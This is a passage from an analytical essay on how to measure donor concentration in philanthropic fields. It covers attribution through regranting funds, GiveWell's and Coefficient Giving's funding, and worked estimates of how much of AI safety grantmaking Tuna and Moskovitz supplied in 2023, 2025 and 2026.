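If the other donors are completely unknown, A could be one of them. The change in the broad-based case could then be anywhere from a fall of 0.074, if the other donors are all small, to a rise of 0.060, if A supplied the whole fund. Putting the unknown money on a single line gives a figure inside that range, so it can't serve as an upper limit. It is better to report both ends of the range.

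### Several funds with the same backer

Checking funds one at a time can also give the wrong answer. In another invented field, ten funds each make 5% of the grants. A gave nothing directly but supplied half of each fund's money, and small donors supplied the rest. Attributing only one fund would lower the index slightly, because A's 2.5% share would replace the fund's 5% share.

Attributing the money in all ten funds to its original donors gives A a 25% share of the field. Together, the funds added 0.025 to the concentration index, whereas A adds 0.0625, so the index more than doubles if the field's remaining donors are all small. Tracing each of the first two funds lowers the index, but tracing each later one raises it because A's share is larger by then. An analyst who stopped after two funds would conclude that attribution lowers concentration.

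The best argument for the common view that tracing money exposes hidden concentration is that a donor who gives only through intermediaries doesn't appear on a list of funders. The more funds that donor supports, the more the list understates the field's dependence on them.

### Grantmakers with several donors

Attribution can instead lower measured concentration when a single name covers several donors. Suppose half of a field's money appears under an adviser's name, but one couple supplied 80% of that half and many small clients supplied the rest. Tracing the money to these donors lowers the largest share from 50% to 40%, and the money's contribution to the index from 0.25 to 0.16. The index would rise only if the couple also gave more than about 11% of the field's money by other routes.

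The invented 80% is close to Good Ventures' share of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 across all causes. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its funding from other donors that year, so listing grants under the adviser's name is becoming a less accurate way to show whose money it is. Attribution raises the couple's total, however, when it adds Moskovitz's giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons.

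The balance can change quickly for the same organisation. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* puts the charity's fundraising for the year at $616 million, 49% more than in 2024, which implies about $413 million for 2024. GiveWell attributed $100 million of the 2024 total, or about 24%, to a commitment from Open Philanthropy. If all the other donors were small, tracing GiveWell's 2024 money to its original donors would raise a global health concentration index only if Tuna and Moskovitz's direct giving was nearly twice as large as GiveWell's grants.

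In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* announced an increase from $175 million to $1 billion, in partnership with Good Ventures. If GiveWell's other donors repeat the roughly $313 million they gave in 2024, the couple will supply about 76% of its money for 2026. Direct giving a little over a quarter as large as GiveWell's grants would then be enough to raise the index. Both thresholds are approximate because some of GiveWell's other donors are also large, but accounting for those donors would not close the gap between the thresholds.

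### Who pays and who chooses

People who agree on these figures can still disagree about what they mean. Jack Lewars, who founded the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, argues that GiveWell is no real counterweight to Coefficient Giving, because Coefficient Giving has sent so much of its global health money through GiveWell that GiveWell could even be considered an extension of it. Lewars discloses a conflict of interest, since he manages a global health fund that could gain if donors spread their money more widely.

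Lewars made the argument when the 2026 commitment was still $175 million, and the increase makes it stronger. GiveWell expects its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026), so Coefficient Giving's commitment alone could cover most or all of them.

Lewars tests for excessive concentration by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. This is a harder test than either of the two measures, because a donor with a 60% share whom others would quickly replace is less of a danger than a donor with a 30% share whom nobody could replace. The danger also depends on how likely the donor is to leave, which shares don't show.

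Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell has been unpredictable. After the previous commitment, in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge, based largely on expected future money that depends on volatile assets. It says it could become a far larger or far smaller funder of GiveWell's recommendations, and that this giving is more sensitive than its other grants to changes in its cost-effectiveness standard.

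But GiveWell would not disappear without Coefficient Giving. About three-quarters of the money it raised in 2024 came from other donors, and in 2025 it raised $189 million more than it directed to programmes, which may give it some cushion. "Extension" was too strong a word for GiveWell's finances in 2024 but is more accurate in 2026, at least while the surge lasts.

The opposing view is that a regrantor that chooses its own grants adds independent judgement, whoever pays. If GiveWell's researchers pick different programmes from those Coefficient Giving's staff would have picked, a mistake by one team doesn't affect all the grants. Lewars's own worries about blind spots support this view. Lewars argues that several people thinking independently in different organisations are a better safeguard than the same people in one office, and GiveWell has its own research team of 79.

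A grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how far the two views can differ. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, with $212 million from Good Ventures and $64 million from GiveWell. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore supplied at least 77% of the money, but GiveWell researched and recommended the whole grant. Coefficient Giving probably still had a say, since only part of its contribution came from the money it had set aside for GiveWell's recommendations.

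Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much GiveWell's separate judgement is worth. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, more evidence-backed grants as a modestly valuable way to diversify Coefficient Giving's approach. Another leader thinks comparing the two organisations' cost-effectiveness already captures this benefit. The organisations have a common origin, discuss research questions and sometimes evaluate grants together, so their judgements are probably less independent than those of two unrelated organisations.

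Lewars's argument about money and the reply about judgement concern different risks. In the invented case of the small fund, if A stopped giving, the field would lose 65% of its money, made up of the 60% that A gives directly to projects and the 5% that A contributes as half of the fund's budget. If A had poor judgement, the mistakes would directly affect only the 60%, because the fund's managers choose where its 10% goes. Attributing money to its original donors produces the 65% figure, which measures only the risk of losing A's money.

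In the broad-based case, attribution makes the field look much less concentrated, but the fund's managers still choose 30% of the grants. The lower index therefore doesn't mean their blind spots matter less. GiveWell reports that most of its donors leave the allocation to its staff, so a few people can decide how to spend many donors' money.

To study judgement, the analyst should calculate the same two measures from a column showing who chose each grant. The recommender column is a good start, but a donor who often rejects an adviser's suggestions is also making some of the choices.

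The person who formally makes a decision may still consider the donor's views. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. EA Funds described a similar problem in 2023. Some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than the Open Philanthropy employee assessing EA Funds thought necessary, even though Open Philanthropy's grants came with few restrictions and most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere.

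Overlapping staff made it harder to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy. The chairs of the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund also worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed the funds. When the two organizations decided to separate, they changed the staffing as well as the funding. They wanted, among other things, to reduce projects' reliance on a single funder and to bring more perspectives into grantmaking.

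A payment table would show the change in funding but not the change in chairs. An analyst could better judge a fund's independence by looking for projects it supported after its main donor turned them down. EA Funds hoped the separation would let it pursue work that it considered highly promising but Open Philanthropy did not.

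## A worked estimate for AI safety funding

The public figures are rough, but they are enough to estimate the largest donor's share of the field's money and to identify which missing facts could change that estimate. The calculations below use the household rule, so Tuna and Moskovitz count as one donor, "the couple". For each year, the analyst lists the funders, removes duplicates, traces each entry to its original donors and calculates each donor's share.

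### Three funders in 2023

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives 2023 figures of $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for SFF and $4.3 million for the LTFF. On these figures, Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total was 57% and the Herfindahl index was 0.47.

Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022. Crediting it with 40% of the LTFF's grants shifts $1.7 million to Open Philanthropy, raising its share to 59% and the index to 0.49. Even if it had supplied all of the LTFF's money, its share would have been only 63%.

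The choice of which funding sources to count matters more. The same survey estimates that AI companies contributed about $32 million to safety research in 2023 and academic research about $11 million. Adding both to the total cuts Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 37%, so anyone quoting a share needs to specify what the total includes. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 cover grantmakers only.

### The 2025 list

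The *AI safety funder bulletin* is a convenient starting point because it gives one annual figure for each funder. Its edition of 1 November 2026 has these amounts for 2025:

| Funder | 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Original donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Public grants from two of its funds | Mostly the couple |
| Longview | $60 million | A staff member's post | Unnamed clients |
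| SFF | $35 million | Published recommendations | Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | A forum page | Macroscopic |
| AISTOF | $15 million | Estimate | Unnamed |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Funding announcement | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Manifund | $6 million | Its own data | Mostly unnamed |
| LTFF | $1.2 million | Grants database | Several, shares unknown |
| Total | $566.2 million | | |

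Coefficient Giving has 72% of the total, and the index is 0.54. The July edition had $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $10 million for AISTOF and $3 million for the LTFF, but the revisions don't change either result.

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and for-profit investments. It isn't seeking donations, so the table treats it as an institution spending its own money. An analyst who found that it still depended on an outside donor would have to trace its $30 million further.

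The LTFF figure is the smallest in the table and the best documented. EA Funds' grants database and its separate payout chart both show that the LTFF made 20 grants worth $1,156,340 in 2025. AISTOF's $15 million is much less certain, because Manifund's Trace database itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to that fund. But if AISTOF gave $10 million or $20 million instead, Coefficient Giving's share would change by less than one percentage point.

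The $409 million in Coefficient Giving's row consists of 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 grants worth $85.0 million from its GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million is a different measure, covering its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Excluding the GCR Opportunities Fund doesn't reconcile the two totals, because the remaining $324.3 million is less than $351 million. Either the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list is missing some grants or Coefficient Giving counts part of the GCR Opportunities Fund's work as AI fieldbuilding.

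Using $351 million instead of $409 million lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 69% and the index to 0.50. The calculations below use $409 million because it comes from itemised grants that other people can check. Anyone checking it should save a dated copy of the list, because the totals can change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants.

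The table also leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. The Astralis Foundation, which pools donations for AI safety work in Europe and Asia, has no 2025 figure, but it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year. Adding both would reduce Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 69%. The estimates below leave both out because Astralis's 2025 total is a guess.

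### Overlap between the rows

The *bulletin* warns that some money may appear in more than one row but adds that this "shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers", a claim that is easy to test.

One duplicate is visible in the public records. AISTOF made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and this money is probably counted in both funders' rows. Removing it from Manifund's row lowers that row to about $4.2 million and the total to $564.4 million.

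Coefficient Giving's 2025 award of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact creates almost no double counting, even though BlueDot now makes grants of its own. BlueDot's published grants for 2025 totaled $9,516, so almost all of the money was still paying for its other work or sitting in its account.

AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF could have received more of their money from Coefficient Giving than the records show. At most, all $20.4 million left in their three rows came from Coefficient Giving. In that case, the analyst would delete the three rows as duplicates if Coefficient Giving's $409 million already includes the gifts behind those grants, and otherwise move the $20.4 million into Coefficient Giving's row.

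| Treatment of the three funds | Total | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $566.2 million | 72.2% | 0.54 |
| Known duplicate removed | $564.4 million | 72.5% | 0.54 |
| All their money moved to Coefficient Giving | $564.4 million | 76.1% | 0.60 |
| All their money removed as duplicates | $544.0 million | 75.2% | 0.58 |

The *bulletin*'s statement holds up. The assumption is certainly too strong, since AISTOF has several donors and Manifund has many, but even so it raises Coefficient Giving's share by less than four percentage points. The regranting funds are too small for their donors' identities to affect this result much.

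### Tracing Coefficient Giving's money

Coefficient Giving directed $200 million from other donors in 2025. If all of it had gone to AI safety and been counted in the $409 million, the couple would have supplied only $209 million, or 37% of the field's total. That would lower their share by 35 percentage points, nearly ten times the largest change that the three regranting funds could produce.

The effect on the index also depends on who the clients are. The index would fall from 0.54 to 0.16 if they were many small donors, but only to 0.28 if one person had given the whole $200 million.

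But that assumption is extreme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes that Open Philanthropy recommended. If "mostly" means more than half, and the same was true of 2025 alone, then less than about $100 million of that year's outside money could have gone to AI safety, and the couple's share would be at least 55%.

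A central estimate must be below $100 million, because the outside money that didn't go to global health also paid for farm animal welfare, biosecurity and other causes. A reasonable guess is $50 million, a quarter of the outside money. The couple's share is then $359 million out of $564.4 million, or 64%. The placeholder suggested earlier, a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money, would be $82 million and would reduce the couple's share to 58%. The Chronicle's report supports the smaller amount but doesn't rule out the larger one.

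Coefficient Giving's public database used to leave out most grants that other donors paid for, and it may still leave out many. If it does, the analyst should add the clients' $50 million to the total instead of subtracting it from Coefficient Giving's row. The couple's share would then be $409 million out of $614.4 million, or 67%. Even if the clients had given $200 million to AI safety, the couple's share would be 54%, not the 37% that subtracting would give.

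Attribution lowers the couple's share below Coefficient Giving's 72.5% if outside donors' money in the $409 million exceeds the couple's money in other funders' rows, and raises it if the reverse is true. AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF total only $20.4 million. If outside donors supplied more than 5% of the $409 million, the couple's share therefore falls even if all the money in those three rows was theirs, unless they also gave through Longview.

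For 2025, the common claim that attribution reveals higher concentration is probably wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows whether the $409 million passes the 5% mark. Coefficient Giving could settle this by publishing how much of the money in its listed AI safety grants came from outside donors. Each $10 million from those donors lowers the couple's share by about 1.8 percentage points.

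### Limits for the unattributed money

In the central case, the money divides as follows:

| Original donor, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna and Moskovitz | $359 million | 63.6% |
| Tallinn | $35 million | 6.2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5.3% |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | 1.8% |
| Unattributed | $130.4 million | 23.1% |

The unattributed line combines $60 million from Longview's clients, $50 million from Coefficient Giving's, and the $20.4 million from AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF. Splitting the LTFF's $1.2 million among its donors would change no share by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

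In the central case, the index is 0.46 if all the unattributed money came from one additional donor and 0.41 if it came from very many small ones.

The truth is somewhere in between, and what little is known about Longview suggests that most of its money came from relatively few people, but that assuming "many" gives nearly the right index. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That is equivalent to only 2.5% of the $60 million in Longview's row. Most of the rest presumably came from a much smaller number of rich clients. Ten clients giving equal amounts would add only about 0.001 to the index, and a single client giving the whole $60 million would add 0.011.

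Neither treatment allows for the couple being among the unnamed donors. The high case therefore credits the couple with all the money from AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF, and assumes that none of the money in Coefficient Giving's row came from outside donors. The low case assumes that $100 million in that row came from outside donors, and credits the couple with nothing from the three funds.

| 2025 | Low | Central | High |
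|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money in Coefficient Giving's row | $100 million | $50 million | $0 |
| The couple's share | 55% | 64% | 76% |
| Unattributed money | 32% | 23% | 11% |
| Index, unattributed money from many donors | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Index, unattributed money from one donor | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Attribution lowers both measures in the low and central cases and raises both in the high case. The outer limits for the couple's share are wider, at 37% and 87%. The lower limit uses the full $200 million of outside money. The upper limit assumes the couple also supplied everything in Longview's row, which is unlikely because they have their own adviser. These limits belong in a note because putting them in the headline would suggest they are about as plausible as the middle.

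### Expectations for 2026

Coefficient Giving's share of funding is smaller in the 2026 column because other funders are growing faster. The evidence for that column is much weaker, since many of its figures are plans, targets or extrapolations.

Longview is the clearest example. The July edition projected $350 million from it for 2026, about a fifth of the column's total at the time. The total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled the increase to cover the full year. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed. If the website's totals were right, Longview had already moved $177 million in 2026 by June, so $200 million may be too low. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

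Later results have replaced some of the other estimates. SFF recommended $63.13 million in its main round, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The total is more than twice the $30 million estimated for SFF in the July edition. The table below uses this amount instead of the rounded $64 million in the November list. The amount will need further updates, because SFF has revised the round down by about $1.4 million since announcing it. Three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, don't belong in the AI safety total.

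Lightcone Commons expects about $45 million for its first round, nearly twice the $24.3 million on its original list. It has stopped publishing most funders' amounts, so the only figures for Tallinn and Moskovitz are the tentative $10 million and $5 million in *Lightcone Commons*. The other $30 million has no full public breakdown.

Two duplicates have to come out. The LTFF's contribution of about $2 million to Lightcone Commons also appears to be in the $4 million listed for the LTFF and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). AISTOF granted $2.8 million through Manifund between January and the start of November. Removing both leaves this central case, in millions of dollars:

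| Funder | Expected in 2026 | The couple | Other identified donor | Unattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 880 | | 120 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | | 250 | |
| Longview | 200 | | | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | | 100 | |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | | | 100 |
| SFF | 63.1 | 29.0 | 34.1 | |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| AISTOF | 40 | | | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | | 20 | |
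| BlueDot Impact | 11 | | | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 10 | | 10 | |
| Manifund | 5.2 | | | 5.2 |
| TAIF and LTFF | 2 | | | 2 |
| Total | 1,846.3 | 914.0 | 424.1 | 508.2 |

The $120 million for Coefficient Giving's other clients is based on the assumption that they supply 12% of its AI safety money, as in the central case for 2025. The GTR AI Safety Fund is new, and its $10 million is a rough annual share of the €50 million that the German investor Jan Beckers has committed over three to seven years. BlueDot's $11 million could include money already counted in Coefficient Giving's row. If all of it were double-counted, removing it would change the couple's share by about 0.3 percentage points.

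When the money is attributed to organisations, Coefficient Giving has 54% of the expected total and the index is 0.33. The couple has about half when it is attributed to original donors instead. Their share is below 54% because excluding Coefficient Giving's other clients subtracts 6.5 percentage points, while including Moskovitz's giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons adds 1.8.

| 2026 | Low | Central | High |
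|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money in Coefficient Giving's row | $250 million | $120 million | $0 |
| The couple's share | 42% | 50% | 61% |
| Unattributed money | 35% | 28% | 16% |
| Index, unattributed money from many donors | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Index, unattributed money from one donor | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The high case also counts all the money from AISTOF, BlueDot, Manifund and TAIF as the couple's, along with everything in Lightcone Commons except Tallinn's $10 million.

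In the central case, it is no longer clear from the index whether attribution raises or lowers concentration. The index is 0.33 by organisation. After attribution, it is 0.27 if the unattributed money came from many people and 0.34 if it came from one. The higher figure assumes a hypothetical donor who gives $508 million, twice as much as the OpenAI Foundation.

Astralis hasn't named its donors, but it has published enough to rule out a single donor behind all the unattributed money. It says its money comes from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", with no single donor dominating. If the analyst treats Astralis's $100 million as twelve equal gifts and leaves the rest of the unattributed money with one donor, the index falls from 0.34 to 0.32, just below the figure calculated by organisation.

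Other uncertainties affect the couple's share more:

- **Longview.** With July's $350 million, the couple's share falls to 46% and unattributed money rises to a third of the total.
- **The OpenAI Foundation.** It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It has published no list of these grants. If $130 million is the right figure for the year, the couple's share rises to 53%.
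- **Multi-year grants.** Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a total of commitments. Spreading its grants to Epoch AI and Redwood Research evenly over their terms would remove about $80 million from 2026 and lower the couple's share to 48%.

The change in how the *bulletin* measures Coefficient Giving matters more than any of these. Its 2025 figure adds up grants in the public database, but its 2026 figure is what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. By mid-October, the database showed only $287 million for 2026 from the same two funds, and it didn't include the $160 million grant to Resolution. Someone who repeated the 2025 method would attribute 25% of the 2026 total to Coefficient Giving instead of 54%, and might report that funding had become much less concentrated when most of the apparent drop came from a delay in publishing grants.

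Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. When a company works on AI safety, the cash invested in it belongs in an AI safety tally, labelled as an investment, and the gift of shares in a global health tally. Adding the two tallies together would count much of the same money twice.

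### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to see the range, the size of the unattributed part and the rules without opening a spreadsheet. For 2025, a short report could read:

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied about 64% of the $564 million that eight AI safety grantmakers gave in 2025 (low estimate 55%, high estimate 76%). We could not identify the donors of 23% of the money. The Herfindahl index is 0.41 if that money came from many people and 0.46 if it came from one. When the money is grouped by organisation instead of donor, the largest share is 72% and the index is 0.54.

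The percentages have no decimals because the guess about Coefficient Giving's clients could by itself be wrong by tens of millions of dollars. The figures by organisation show what changed when the money was attributed to its original donors.

Below the summary, the analyst should state the rules and sources:

1. **Coverage.** The funders on the list, the funders left out, and the definition of AI safety. Here the tally includes all of SFF's 2025 round, although some of it went to other causes.
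2. **Original donor.** The household rule, with Macroscopic treated as an institution spending its own money.
3. **Netting.** Which duplicates the analyst removed, and from whose row. Here it was $1.75 million, from Manifund's.
4. **Attribution.** How much of each intermediary's money went to which donor, with every guess marked. The $50 million for Coefficient Giving's clients is the most important guess.
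5. **Timing.** Whether each figure is a payment, a commitment, a recommendation or a forecast.
6. **Date.** When the analyst copied each source, with the saved copies attached.

The 2026 figures should be labeled "expected" wherever they appear and updated from the funders' own pages, starting with the largest rows. Trace, which had grown to $3.5 billion of grants by 1 November 2026, can help with the updates. But in late August Manifund still listed Lightcone Commons among Trace's planned sources, so an analyst should check whether that round is in the data before relying on the total.

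The 59% for 2023 and the 64% for 2025 don't show how dependence on the couple changed, because the first covers three funders and the second covers eight. Among the original three, Coefficient Giving's share before attribution rose from 57% in 2023 to 92% in 2025. Part of that increase comes from the broader definition behind its $409 million for 2025. Counting only the $157 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical AI safety that year would put its share at 81%.

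The expected fall in the couple's share, from 64% in 2025 to about half in 2026, needs the same caution, because the list grows from eight rows to thirteen and Coefficient Giving's figure changes from listed grants to commitments. A report should also give dollar amounts. In the central cases, the couple's giving rises from $359 million to $914 million while their share falls, so the field would have far more money to replace if they stopped.
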